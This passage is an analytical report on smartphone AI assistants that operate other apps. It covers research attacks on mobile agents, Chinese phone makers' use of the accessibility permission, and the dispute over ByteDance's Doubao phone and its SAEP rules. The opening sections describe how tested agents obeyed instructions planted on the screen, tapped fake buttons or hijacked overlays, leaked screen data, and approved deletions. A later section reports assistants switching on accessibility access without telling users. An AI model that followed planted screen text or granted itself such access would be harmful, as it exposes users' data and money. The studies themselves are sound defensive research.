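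On average, an agent fell for 6.3 of the 11 attacks. The commercial agents fell for between four and seven, and the prototypes for seven or eight. An agent counts in the table if an attack succeeded at least once:

| Attack | Prototypes affected (of 5) | Commercial agents affected (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands worded to seem acceptable | 5 | 0 |
| Odd strings of text that confuse the model | 5 | 0 |
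| Instructions displayed on the screen | 5 | 1 |
| Fake buttons | 5 | 1 |
| Fake app icons | 3 | 0 |
| Changes to the screen's underlying structure | 3 | 4 |
| Invisible layer that catches taps | 5 | 2 |
| Pop-up that appears just before a tap | 5 | 2 |
| Fake app with the real app's internal name | 0 | 4 |
| Fake app that intercepts links | 0 | 4 |
| Private data in the system log | 0 | 3 |

Two of the prototypes could not be run in three of the tests. The paper's introduction says that the invisible layer and the pop-up each succeeded against every agent, but its results show that each succeeded against seven of the nine.

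The commercial agents were better at resisting attacks on the language model. Three of the four ignored instructions planted on the screen. Wu and colleagues attribute this kind of resistance to the agents' cautious design, in which the model works out what the user wants and a fixed script handles much of the remaining work. The fourth agent followed the planted instructions in eight of ten trials when it read the screen as an image, but never when it used the text and layout that Android supplies.

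This protection may not last. Fixed scripts break easily, and all four commercial agents failed when the researchers altered the screen's underlying structure. A maker that wants its assistant to handle unfamiliar apps has to let the model make more of the decisions, which makes the assistant more like the prototypes. The results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about newer assistants that plan from screenshots.

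The commercial agents also had their own flaws, caused by the shortcuts they use to open apps. Some prototypes tap an app's icon as a person would, but a commercial agent may ask Android for the app by its internal name or use a link to a particular page. A fake app could receive these requests, and some of the links contained the user's food searches or home and work addresses. In the test of internal names, the researchers first replaced the real app with the fake one, which would be hard to do unnoticed on someone else's phone.

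Two device makers acknowledged the researchers' reports and thanked them, but customers cannot tell from this whether the companies fixed the flaws. The paper does not name the products, so owners cannot check whether theirs was included.

### Leaks of what is on the screen

When an assistant's model runs on a server, someone could steal screen data from the phone, on its way to the server, or from the server. The studies' evidence is mainly about the phone.

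Wu and colleagues found that one commercial agent wrote details of the screen and the positions of its taps to Android's system log. Another logged several rounds of the user's instructions. The researchers read the log with Android's debugging tools, which a normal downloaded app cannot use, so the immediate danger was limited. But the log held private information that the user had no reason to expect there.

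Four of the five agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues saved each screenshot in the phone's shared storage before the PC collected it. An app with access to that storage could copy or replace the image, and replacement succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of the four. The fifth agent sent its screenshots straight to the PC without saving a file, which prevented the attack.

Three of these agents also exposed text as they typed it, because they sent it through a channel that any app could listen to. In the test, a malicious app that needed no permissions captured a name from a calendar entry every time. Developers can prevent this by restricting which apps may receive the text.

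None of these tests examined what happens on the server. Zhang and colleagues excluded attacks on the service behind the agent, and Qian and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not read its network traffic. Testing the phone cannot confirm or refute ByteDance's reported assurance that its server does not store screen images, because that would require inspecting the server.

A well-protected server would not stop every leak. In the attack on Gemini, the assistant put the titles of the victim's meetings into a web address and opened it, so the attacker did not have to break into Google's systems.

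### Defences and their measured effect

Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if a person gives the answer. Qian and colleagues tested how agents respond when an app's own dialog asks whether to delete files. The agents refused in 59 of 60 trials when nothing on the earlier screen explained the request. When the malicious app had first displayed a plausible reason for deleting files, they approved in 34 of 60 trials, including all ten trials of one agent.

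App developers wrote confirmation dialogs for people, and the dialogs offer much less protection when an agent can press the button. A confirmation is safer if it comes from the phone's system and the assistant cannot answer it. Even then, the phone needs a way to decide when to ask. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents commonly let the model decide, but it may not recognise a dangerous action if an attacker has already misled it about what is on the screen. They recommend deciding by rules based on the action itself.

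Asking the user to approve every step is not a good solution either, because people may stop reading the requests. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), published on Google's blog, quotes Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle, who calls this consent fatigue and says that long tasks make it exponentially worse.

**Handing control back.** An assistant can also stop at a sensitive screen, such as a login or payment page, and let the user finish. In the study by Wu and colleagues, all four commercial agents left some steps to the user, but only one of the five prototypes did. The researchers did not measure how much this helped. Handing control back should work well against unwanted purchases, but it would not have stopped Gemini from revealing meeting titles, because that involved no payment or login. It also doesn't solve the problem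 of a convincing fake login page, which may fool the user too.

When Qian and colleagues restricted agents to certain apps, the attack became more reliable, even though keeping an assistant out of banking apps ought to reduce the damage from an attack. An agent that ended up in a forbidden app treated this as an error and went directly back to the permitted one, which was the malicious app. The attacker could then redirect the agent's next tap.

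The restriction failed because the agent detected the forbidden app only after tapping in it. A limit enforced by the operating system, like the one in Google's Computer Control, could block the tap itself. The experiment is an argument against relying on the agent to enforce its own limits, not against limits in general.

**Checking the screen before each tap.** Wu and colleagues added several checks to Mobile-Agent-v2, one of the prototypes. The agent compared each planned action with the items actually on the screen, checked more strictly that text on the screen matched the user's request, and examined the screen again before acting. The researchers then repeated the attacks:

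| Attack | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions displayed on the screen | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Fake buttons | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harmful commands | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fake app icons | 10 of 10 | None |
| Invisible layer that catches taps | 10 of 10 | None |
| Pop-up just before a tap | 10 of 10 | None |

These fairly simple changes produced a large improvement, which suggests that many of the prototypes' failures come from missing precautions. But the comparison covers only one agent and a few trials, and an attacker who knew about the checks could try to get around them. The checks were also less complete against misleading content than against misplaced taps, because it is easier for software to verify that a button hasn't moved than that text on the screen isn't meant to manipulate the model.

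Liu and colleagues trained a small open model to ignore misleading text by giving it examples of attacks paired with the correct response. Planted text misled this version in 30.6% of cases, compared with 61.5% for the model without extra training and 74.6% for a version trained only on normal tasks. Training on normal tasks had made the model better at its job but easier to deceive, so a developer who tests only whether the assistant completes its tasks could miss the added risk.

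### From laboratory tests to real users

The rates in these studies probably overstate the danger in some respects. Researchers put the misleading text on the screen where the agent would encounter it, while a real attacker has to get an assistant to view a listing or message during a suitable task. Tap redirection works only if the victim installs the malicious app and then asks the agent to use it. The attacker also has to know roughly how long that agent takes to respond and where the buttons are in the target app, although a test on a similar phone can reveal both.

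The rates may be too low in other respects. Most of the tests used a fixed attack, but criminals can keep trying until something works. When Liu and colleagues combined two kinds of misleading text on a set of 18 tasks, one agent went wrong in 83.3% of cases, up from 50.0%. Criminals can also reach many people at little cost. If a million assistants read a malicious listing and only one in a thousand followed its instructions, the attacker would still hijack a thousand phones.

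The best evidence on shipped products comes from two 2025 studies, one of Gemini and one of the four unnamed commercial agents. They show that companies released assistants with exploitable flaws. Google has since changed its defences, and neither study can be used to determine how often attacks now succeed on any phone on sale. The higher and more precise success rates come mostly from prototypes.

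The researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own accounts or in test environments, and none of the studies documents a theft from a real user. Google's Kleidermacher and Liderman wrote in August 2026 that the hijacking of agents is "not a hypothetical threat". They cite research, media reports and a statement from Apple about what researchers have shown, but do not name an attack on a phone user. Google also has an interest in stressing the danger, because they argue in the post against parts of an EU order that would give rival assistants deeper access to Android.

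Real attacks could be hard to recognise. A hijacked assistant works through the victim's own phone and accounts, so an unwanted order or message may look like something the victim did. A victim who reports the incident may also have no record of the text that caused it. The lack of a named victim is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it would be much stronger evidence if phones kept a reliable log of what their assistants had read and done.

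## Chinese phone makers' use of the accessibility permission

When the Doubao phone went on sale in December 2025, Honor, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo already had assistants that worked in other companies' apps. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) cites the research company QuestMobile, which counted 535 million users of the six largest Chinese makers' assistants in September 2025, up 65 million from a year earlier. Standalone AI apps had 287 million users. Many of the assistants' users may only set alarms or ask about the weather, so the 535 million figure shows how many people the makers could reach with screen automation, not how many used it.

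Several makers used Android's accessibility service to give their assistants access to other apps. *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site DoNews, names Honor as an example and calls the method a shortcut. It is easy to build and works in a wide range of apps, but the assistant in effect impersonates the user.

### The 2017 complaint about WeChat messages

Phone makers and app companies were already fighting over this kind of access when assistants could only make suggestions. At the end of 2016, Huawei launched Magic Live on the Honor Magic, a phone from Honor, then a Huawei brand. The service suggested restaurants and films based on the user's text messages (Yang, 2017, *Huawei, Tencent argue over user data*).

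A dispute began when Magic Live drew on conversations in WeChat, which belongs to Tencent. It concerned Huawei's right to collect data from the app, according to TechNode (2017), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report of 3 August. Tencent reported Huawei to regulators, alleging privacy violations, according to Caixin. China's industry ministry said it was investigating and urged the two companies to settle the matter peacefully, China Daily (2017) reported.

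Senior managers from Tencent and Huawei met on 11 August. Tencent's vice president Ding Ke then said that Huawei had acted in good faith but that the companies had different philosophies. Ding added that Tencent did not read or analyse its users' chats, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat Will Not Access and Analyze Users' Chats, Tencent VP Pledges*.

Tencent had a sound privacy argument, because a WeChat conversation includes messages from people who never bought an Honor phone or agreed to Honor's terms. It also had a commercial reason to object, because WeChat offers its own bookings and payments, and a phone that reads a conversation about dinner can recommend a restaurant before WeChat does.

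Tencent and Huawei may have clashed again in late 2025. Sacks writes that a few weeks before the Doubao phone appeared, WeChat users reported that Tencent might have blocked Huawei's assistant, Xiaoyi, from starting calls.

### Tests of the permission on real phones

Because phone makers build their own versions of Android, they can let their assistants turn on the accessibility service without the user's involvement. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank linked to a Chinese media group, evaluated six phones with AI agents and interviewed phone makers, engineers and legal scholars. According to Sacks, the institute found that assistants turned on the accessibility permission without notifying the user. They could then read all the private content on the screen, including chat logs and bank card passwords.

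Some phones turned the permission off when the task was over. Others turned it on to hail a ride with the Didi app and left it on. Privacy experts told the institute that users should be notified before the permission comes on and have a switch to control it, but the study called actual practice "rather chaotic".

A Legal Daily reporter found similar differences in a separate check, described in an article that the newspaper 海峡都市报 (2025) reprinted in March. Some assistants asked the user to turn on the accessibility service, while others had it on by default. Some had no option to turn it off. Neither the article nor Sacks's account of the Nanfang study names the phones.

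Android normally hides password fields from accessibility services, so the passwords the assistants saw may have been ones that an app displayed openly or took through its own keypad. In *手机越“懂”你,隐私越透明?* (王, 2025), the computer scientist Li Ruiyuan lists these keypads among the things a phone assistant can read, along with bank card details and chats.

Both tests examined what the assistants could do, and neither shows that any maker collected a password or read a chat unrelated to the task. Still, a permission that stays on after the assistant books a taxi also covers the banking app that the user opens an hour later, and the user has no reason to suspect it. Turning the permission off after each task helps, but less so if the assistant can turn it back on without asking.

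### The makers' case

The makers' most obvious argument is convenience. In September 2026 a writer for the technology site 智东西 asked Honor's assistant, YOYO, to book an evening flight from Beijing to Dali, plan a five-day trip, save the plan as a note and set a reminder to pack. YOYO worked through dozens of steps, and the writer only had to confirm at the end. The article, *巨头鏖战AI智能体终端，用Agent重做一遍操作系统，荣耀先交卷了* (2026), is very favourable, but being spared those steps would appeal to most people who book trips on their phones.

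The user also asked for all of this, since someone who tells an assistant to find a flight presumably expects it to look at flights. Access is limited if the permission lasts only as long as the task, and the phones that turned the permission off after use come closest to this.

Screen automation also lets assistants use apps that offer them no interface. Zhang Chong, who runs AI products for Honor's operating system, says in *一句话调动十几个App，手机厂商抢夺AI时代的“调度权”* (李, 2026) that Honor's assistant, YOYO, uses an interface where there is one and otherwise operates the screen, which is slower but works more generally. This is a reasonable argument for screen automation, because small developers may not have the money to build an interface. If assistants could use only interfaces, they might end up working only with the biggest companies' apps.

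### The critics' case

Critics reply that the user's request doesn't cover everything the assistant sees. Someone who asks for a taxi hasn't clearly agreed to let the assistant read a friend's message that appears during the booking. Chen Tianhao, a Tsinghua University professor whom Sacks quotes, argues that people who want convenience are unknowingly giving a single agent information that was once scattered across many apps.

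It is also hard to tell users in advance what they are agreeing to. Chinese privacy law, like the EU's, requires a company to have a specific purpose for collecting personal information. The data law scholar Wang Yuan says this requirement doesn't work when an agent decides for itself what to do next, because the company can't know the final purpose when it collects the information.

Many of the assistants sent screenshots to a server to work out what was on them, according to 海峡都市报. Yang Zijiang, a Beijing lawyer, told the reporter that users had no way of knowing whether makers trained their models on those images or removed personal details first. Li Ruiyuan recommends assistants that run on the phone itself, which would keep most of this data away from the maker. Such assistants could still read more than they need or press the wrong button.

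The makers' privacy terms did not settle these doubts. Huang Yan, another lawyer in the article, said some makers had improved their protection of personal information but still didn't explain clearly enough what they used it for. The data can pass between the phone maker, an AI company, the app and a cloud provider, so it is hard to decide who is responsible for a leak. Yang wants the terms to specify who handles the data, who else receives it and why, and also wants a separate pop-up every time an assistant collects sensitive information.

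That last proposal would be impractical because an assistant that reads the screen can encounter sensitive information at almost any step. Asking once per app, as Google's Computer Control does, seems more workable, though the user still doesn't learn from the request what the assistant will read there.

Yang also objects that apps lose advertising and customers' time, while the assistant's maker benefits from a service that someone else paid to build. Some makers advertised that their assistants worked without any changes by app developers. Yang argues that these makers still need the developers' permission as well as the user's consent (dual authorisation), and that assistants should work through interfaces the apps provide and follow the apps' security controls.

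### Where the user's command falls short

The argument that a user's command justifies an assistant's access is weaker when the assistant acts without one. Magic Live offered suggestions unprompted, and the makers are again promoting assistants that act before the user asks. *从聊天到办事* (杨, 2026, a different DoNews writer with the same surname) reports that Huawei's HarmonyOS 7 can recognise what is on the screen and offer a service unprompted. Honor advertises proactive services in more than a thousand situations. To offer help at the right moment, an assistant has to monitor activity on the phone beforehand, so its access can't be limited to the duration of a task.

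Confirmation at the end of a task has limits too. 智东西 puts YOYO's accuracy on complex tasks at 87%, so it would get about one in eight wrong. A user who checks only the final screen may easily spot a wrong date on a plane ticket but would have trouble spotting a message sent to the wrong person earlier in the task.

There may not even be a final check, because many Chinese apps let customers make small payments without a password. In Wang's example, an assistant chooses a coffee based on the user's habits, fills in the address and pays, all without the user touching the phone. Yang and the legal scholar Ren Longlong both advise people to turn off password-free payment for their assistants. This is sensible, but it leaves customers to add a safeguard that the phone makers could have built in.

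### What the makers do in 2026

The makers now talk more about interfaces, although most haven't given up screen automation:

| Maker | Assistant | Known routes into other apps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honor | YOYO | Interfaces where they exist, otherwise screen automation, subject to regulatory approval |
| Huawei | Xiaoyi | More than 2,000 agents built for HarmonyOS and over 500 partner "skills" |
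| Xiaomi | Super Xiao Ai | Interfaces first; developers adapt their apps with Xiaomi's tools |
| Oppo | Breeno | A mixture of system functions and simulated taps; a link to Alipay's own assistant |
| vivo | Lanxin Xiao V | A mixture of system functions and simulated taps |

Huawei has the most control because it owns its operating system and can turn what apps do into services that its assistant, Xiaoyi, calls directly. Honor builds on Android, so it has to work through the functions Android provides. Xiaomi prefers to use interfaces, which gives developers a real choice, but it has also built miClaw, an agent with high-level permissions that can use more than 50 system tools on its own.

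杨's September article mentions simulated taps on Oppo and vivo phones but does not identify the Android function that delivers them, which could be the accessibility service or INJECT_EVENTS. The difference matters to customers because an accessibility service at least appears in Android's settings, where they may be able to turn it off.

Honor has been the most open about waiting for regulators. In mid-September 2026 it told 李 that it had finished building and testing YOYO's screen automation but would turn it on for the Magic9 series and its Robot Phone only after regulators approved it. Zhang said Honor wanted to work with other companies on rules for screen automation, under the regulators' guidance. YOYO has 160 million monthly users, so the decision affects far more people than the first Doubao phone did.

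It isn't clear how this fits with the Dali trip, which 智东西 described on the same day. YOYO may have booked the flight through an interface, or the writer may have had a test version. *荣耀Magic9系列获首批AI智能体手机入网认证* (财经网, 2026) reported that Honor's chief executive, Li Jian, announced two weeks later that the Magic9 series had received one of the first network-access approvals for "AI agent phones". The short article does not mention whether Honor then turned on screen automation.

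In July 2026, China's internet regulator published the first seven registrations of generative AI services that run on phones, including ones from Huawei, Oppo, vivo and Xiaomi. It added Honor's YOYO Claw in September. In a November article, 杨 cites these registrations as evidence that privacy has become a real condition of entry to the market, but also writes that all five makers leave complex reasoning and long-range planning to the cloud. Long tasks in other companies' apps need such planning, so the registrations give little indication of what happens to the screen data.

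Demonstrations of these assistants have become routine. At a Shanghai AI conference in July, Honor and two smaller competitors showed phones that could book tickets and send messages without the user switching between apps, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026).

Some large app companies now cooperate with the phone makers instead of blocking their assistants. Tencent has confirmed that it is working with several makers on A2A, and Leikeji reports that Oppo's assistant, Breeno, connects to Abao, the assistant of the payment service Alipay. Alipay's affiliate Alibaba, which owns the shopping site Taobao, also supplies AI technology for Breeno and for Honor's assistant, YOYO. These partnerships give the app companies some control over what an assistant may do. They could also give Alibaba some influence over which shopping app YOYO or Breeno opens, although the partnerships alone are no evidence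 that either assistant favours Taobao.

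## ByteDance's Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

ByteDance makes Doubao, China's leading AI app, but it doesn't make phones. Its phone assistant needed deeper system access than a downloaded app can get. Most of the phone makers it approached refused because of concerns about competition and data security, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Huxiu's *豆包二代手机幕后* (2026) names Honor, Samsung and Oppo among the companies that failed to reach a deal with ByteDance. ZTE agreed because it had less to lose, having dropped out of the leading group of phone makers since 2012, when it shipped 65 million phones.

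### The Nubia M153

The first Doubao phone, the Nubia M153, went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495). It was a technical preview for developers and people in the industry, and it sold out immediately. Sales were limited to 30,000 phones, according to *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (辰纹, 2026). In the official demonstration video, the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. Besides ByteDance's own apps, it could operate Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, which compete with ByteDance for shoppers.

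The assistant used the INJECT_EVENTS permission to press buttons in these apps. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) quotes an expert who said the phone treated the assistant "as if it were part of the operating system". Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told the university it was surprising that ZTE had granted such access without the app developers' consent. How quickly the dispute became a full blockade was also surprising.

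According to 符 (2026), *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*, the trouble began on 2 December, when WeChat logged out some users who had let the assistant operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat the next day. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have reacted.

That explanation is plausible for the first few days, since risk controls work automatically. It doesn't explain why Tencent formally refused the assistant in October 2026, after ten months in which it could have reached an arrangement with ByteDance.

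Taobao asked some users to prove they were human, and Alipay also displayed prompts. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers in their apps to turn off the assistant before continuing. The banks' response was milder than WeChat's because customers could still use the banking apps on the same phone.

On 5 December ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating financial apps and some competitive games, and from doing tasks that earn points or rewards. Apps offer these rewards to attract people's attention, which they don't get when a program collects the rewards automatically. According to DoNews's summary of the announcement, ByteDance also proposed writing rules with app companies and defended people's right to make reasonable use of AI. Within five days of going on sale, the assistant could no longer operate WeChat or any financial app.

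### ByteDance's account of consent and data

ByteDance said in a statement on 3 December that the assistant used INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent, and that the user had to start each task and could interrupt it. It also said that the assistant did not make payments or complete identity checks for the user, and that the company did not store screen content in the cloud or train its models on it.

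The statement covers only the phone owner's consent. Sacks asks about bystanders whose information appears in a shared chat or file, who have not consented, and the app developers had not consented either.

Sacks also cites an industry expert who said that data from each new task overwrites the data from the last. That means the data remains somewhere until the next task, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's promise unless "storing" means keeping something permanently.

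According to Sacks, the user in a viral video found that their bank balance was visible both on the Doubao phone and on other devices where they were logged in to Doubao. Other people tried the same thing and found card balances, unpaid bills and digital-currency wallets. The video has been removed from the social media site Xiaohongshu (Little RedNote), but a screen recording survives.

The video doesn't show how the balance reached the other devices. The assistant may have mentioned the balance in a reply, which Doubao copied to the user's other devices with the rest of the conversation. In that case, ByteDance could truthfully say it doesn't store screen images, even though the balance had left the phone. A promise about screen images is of limited use to customers unless it also covers what the assistant writes after reading the screen.

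Later videos accused the assistant of using special permissions to capture protected content, such as the secure keypads in banking apps. ByteDance called this a misunderstanding on 13 December (gmt8press, *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant*, 2025; the title mistranslates "Doubao"). The company said the assistant used the system's ordinary screenshot function and did not capture windows that apps had marked as secure. If so, a bank can hide a balance from the assistant by marking that screen as secure, but many banks may not have expected to need this on a customer's own phone.

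In February 2026 ByteDance responded to reports of a security flaw by accusing others of maliciously exaggerating it. DoNews reports that the company had not received a proper vulnerability report but had already strengthened the assistant's protections. The stronger protections suggest there was something to fix, but they don't show how serious the flaw was.

Reports conflict on whether Chinese regulators intervened. MLex's *Chinese authorities summon ByteDance over AI assistant in new ZTE smartphone* (2025) reported on 12 December that the authorities had summoned ByteDance's representatives, mainly over cybersecurity and data security but also over possible competition problems. The next day, a source familiar with the matter called such reports untrue, according to TechNode.

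Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Sacks, who visited Beijing just after the launch, heard from industry contacts that regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding whether to act. This fits either account, because officials could have spoken to ByteDance without formally summoning it.

### The NaviX Ultra and its new rules

The second Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 at a starting price of 5,999 yuan, two months after ZTE had shown it. 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) reports that Ni Fei, who runs ZTE's phone business, said the company had spent much of that time on security and compliance.

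The phone was a mass-market product. Estimates of the first production run range from about 200,000 to 500,000 phones. Nubia announced that sales had passed 100 million yuan in one second, which would be fewer than 17,000 phones at the starting price.

ByteDance had also changed the assistant to use an app's interface or A2A connection where one exists and fall back on simulated taps where there is none, according to *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (金, 2026). The phone has a separate AI key with a fingerprint reader, which the user presses to confirm payments and other sensitive actions.

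ByteDance offered the phone-operating function as a beta and published rules for it, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), on 14 September. SAEP works as follows:

1. For a notice period of 30 days, the assistant could operate only system apps, ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps, and other apps whose developers had explicitly agreed.
2. A developer can declare its position through a form or ask ByteDance by email to set the permissions. It can refuse for the whole app, for certain pages or for certain intended actions. It can also bar only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content, as 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单*, explains.
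3. When the notice period ended on 14 October, the default changed. ByteDance began to open all apps whose developers had not refused, in stages according to the app's level of risk.
4. Developers can still refuse later or change their minds. ByteDance promises to respond within three working days and publishes an updated list of refusals every Wednesday.

A refusal applies only to the assistant. The phone's owner can still install the app and use it by hand.

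SAEP was an improvement for developers. With the M153, ByteDance had decided which apps the assistant could operate, and developers had no formal way to object (极客公园, *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了*, 2026). Under SAEP, developers can refuse the assistant without using their risk controls against their own customers.

But SAEP falls short of dual authorisation, because ByteDance treats a developer's silence as agreement. A small developer, without a large company's lawyers to read such an announcement, may never hear of it. ByteDance also assesses the risk levels and enforces the refusals itself. Its assistant can still technically operate an app whose developer has refused, so the developer has to trust ByteDance to honour the refusal. ByteDance wrote these rules before the Chinese government's November 2026 notice on phones with preinstalled agents.

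During the notice period, buyers could make little use of the assistant's ability to operate other apps, which had made the first phone famous. In *“豆包手机二代”落地*, 郑 (2026) tested the NaviX Ultra on the day it went on sale and found that the assistant could not post, shop or order food inside WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao, but could use ByteDance's own services.

### The companies behind the refusals

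ByteDance published its list of refusals on 14 October and lengthened it during the day, which is why reports give different totals. 李 (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, counted 151 apps late that morning, and so did Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) the next day. The list had reached 153 apps by the afternoon and 155 by the evening. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) breaks down the final version:

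| Company and its affiliates | Apps | Share of the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 66 | 43% | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba | 23 | 15% | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, Qwen |
| Kuaishou | 14 | 9% | Kuaishou, Kling AI |
| Meituan | 11 | 7% | Meituan |
| Ezviz | 7 | 5% | Home security apps |
| Others | 34 | 22% | DeepSeek, Kimi, Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, banks, phone networks |

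Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan account for 114 of the 155 apps, or almost three quarters. If each of the five named groups made one decision for all its apps, the list represents at most 39 decisions, so fewer companies objected than the total suggests. The total also understates the practical effect, because it counts WeChat the same as a little-used game. ByteDance marked the Tencent and Alibaba entries "including but not limited to", so 155 is a minimum.

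Well-known apps missing from the list in mid-October included all of JD.com's apps, the travel service Ctrip, the video sites iQiyi and Bilibili, several carmakers' remote-control apps, and the apps of most large state banks. ByteDance's rules allowed the assistant to open such apps eventually, but their absence from the list did not mean that the companies welcomed it. The video service Mango TV was also absent at first but had refused by the following week.

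By 22 October the list had grown to 166 apps, the latest total reported. 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) counts 22 additions, including Air China, two recruitment services and the camera maker Hikvision. It compares the new list with the early version of 151 apps, so its count includes some that had already been added by the evening of 14 October, such as the ride-hailing app Didi and Tencent's WorkBuddy. The total rose by only 15, so seven entries must have been removed. Most of these were probably financial apps, because ByteDance stopped listing such apps separately.

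ByteDance now bars the assistant from operating financial apps, whether or not their developers have refused. The ban covers banks, trusts, payment services, online finance and lending. This closes the most dangerous gap in SAEP, since a bank that misses the announcement no longer risks having the assistant operate its app by default.

The state broadcaster CCTV took neither side. According to 快科技's *央视评豆包手机遭上百款App拒绝* (2026), it called the refusals an industry clash that was bound to happen as AI came into practical use, and said companies and regulators would have to work out how to remove barriers without giving up safety.

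### The Honor of Kings logouts

SAEP limits what the assistant does, but it doesn't require apps to accept the phone. On the evening of 24 September, during the notice period, NaviX Ultra owners began reporting that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was logging them out with a warning about the device's environment. Some were logged out within seconds, and Tencent briefly suspended some accounts.

ByteDance apologised the next day. It said the assistant had not performed any operations in the game, and that the company was talking to Tencent but had not yet had a clear answer. One owner, Kai, told 金 that customer service had blamed the network or the account and then sent a feedback form. The form's menu did not include the new phone, so Kai had to select another Nubia model.

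Many owners could play normally again by 2 October, after about eight days. Kai noticed a small update while logging in. Neither company has publicly confirmed the cause, so the episode does not prove that Tencent targeted the phone. Tencent Games prohibits unauthorised third-party software and systems, and it has good reason to stop players from using automation to win. But if ByteDance's account is correct, the people who lost access were playing the game themselves.

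The return of Honor of Kings is consistent with its place on the October list, because owners can play the game by hand but can't have the assistant play it for them.

### The security objection

If money goes to the wrong account, a bank that can't tell the assistant's taps from the customer's won't know why. The customer may have made a mistake, the assistant may have misread the screen, or an attacker may have hijacked the assistant. The cause could determine whether the customer, ByteDance or the bank should bear the loss. 金 writes that nobody yet knows how to correct an assistant's mistakes in complex orders and messages, or whom to hold responsible for them.

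The objection is strongest for financial apps, and ByteDance has largely accepted it by withdrawing from them twice. Competition also doesn't explain the banks' position well, because banks don't depend on advertising or on keeping customers in their apps. American banks have raised the same issue. 金 reports that six of them jointly published principles requiring an AI agent to identify itself and have explicit authorisation before it operates a financial account.

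The fingerprint key partly addresses the objection because it shows that a person was present when a payment went through. It can't show who chose the recipient or the product, although the owner can review both before confirming. It also doesn't prevent harmful actions that don't trigger a fingerprint check. A message to the wrong person can do lasting damage without costing any money, and a shopping platform has to handle refund requests as well as payments.

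吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests different reasons for different kinds of app. Social networks hold private conversations, shopping platforms have to verify that transactions are genuine, and competitive games need to be fair. Ezviz also has reason to be careful, since an assistant operating its home security app could see inside the customer's house. But the list does not give the companies' own reasons, and 符 notes that neither Tencent nor Alibaba has explained its refusal.

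Security may not be the whole explanation for the refusals. SAEP lets developers block the assistant from particular pages or actions, so a shopping platform worried about payments could let it search for products but stop it at the checkout. The large companies instead kept the assistant out of a wide range of apps, including maps and office software.

A complete refusal can reasonably be defended. A partial refusal works only if ByteDance correctly identifies every forbidden page, even after the developer redesigns the app. The assistant can also see saved addresses and past orders while it is only searching. A cautious company might prefer the rule that is simplest to enforce, especially when it has to rely on a competitor to enforce it.

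Much of the difficulty would go away if the phone labelled each of the assistant's actions, because an app could then apply different limits to them and keep a record for disputes. As ByteDance and the press have described it, SAEP lets developers refuse the assistant but doesn't provide this label for developers who might allow it.

A label would still leave open whether an app has to admit the assistant. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in the United States over an agent that shops for its users. According to 金, the court found that the agent's actions came from the user but that Amazon could still block the agent under its terms of service.

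### The commercial objection

Varakantham warned that phone assistants would threaten apps' revenue by reducing the time people spend in the apps. The analyst Zhang Yi gave 金 the example of a hotel booking through Tencent's WeChat. If an assistant makes the booking, Tencent still earns its payment fee and commission, but it loses the advertising revenue from every page the customer would have looked through.

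The loss is greater when the assistant also chooses the seller. In Zhang's example, a user who asks to buy something on JD.com is only saving time. If the user doesn't name a shop, the assistant chooses one, and sellers have little reason to pay Taobao for a higher position in its search results.

Another analyst, Ma Jihua, compared this with what WeChat did to China's phone networks. People stopped paying for text messages and used WeChat instead, leaving the networks to carry the data. Ma thinks a food delivery platform could likewise end up only managing couriers.

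These losses are a real problem for companies that fund free services with advertising. They are a weaker reason to deny customers an assistant, because shoppers may be better off with one that ignores paid placements. That benefit would disappear if the assistant sold its own placements. Zhang expects that Doubao could charge a service fee for the orders it brings in, which would give ByteDance a reason to favor sellers that pay it.

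A commercial deal could resolve part of the dispute. Varakantham suggests that apps could charge for access to their interfaces and share revenue with assistants. Qin Xiang, an AI software engineer, told 金 that travel, food delivery and ticketing companies might accept such a deal in return for more orders. Qin thinks WeChat, Taobao and Alipay would be much harder to persuade because they would give up control of customer relationships, data and recommendations, which a share of revenue can't easily replace.

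### Whether security is a pretext

Some people regard the security objections as a cover for the commercial ones. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University whom Sacks quotes, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that the dispute was fundamentally about who controls access to user data.

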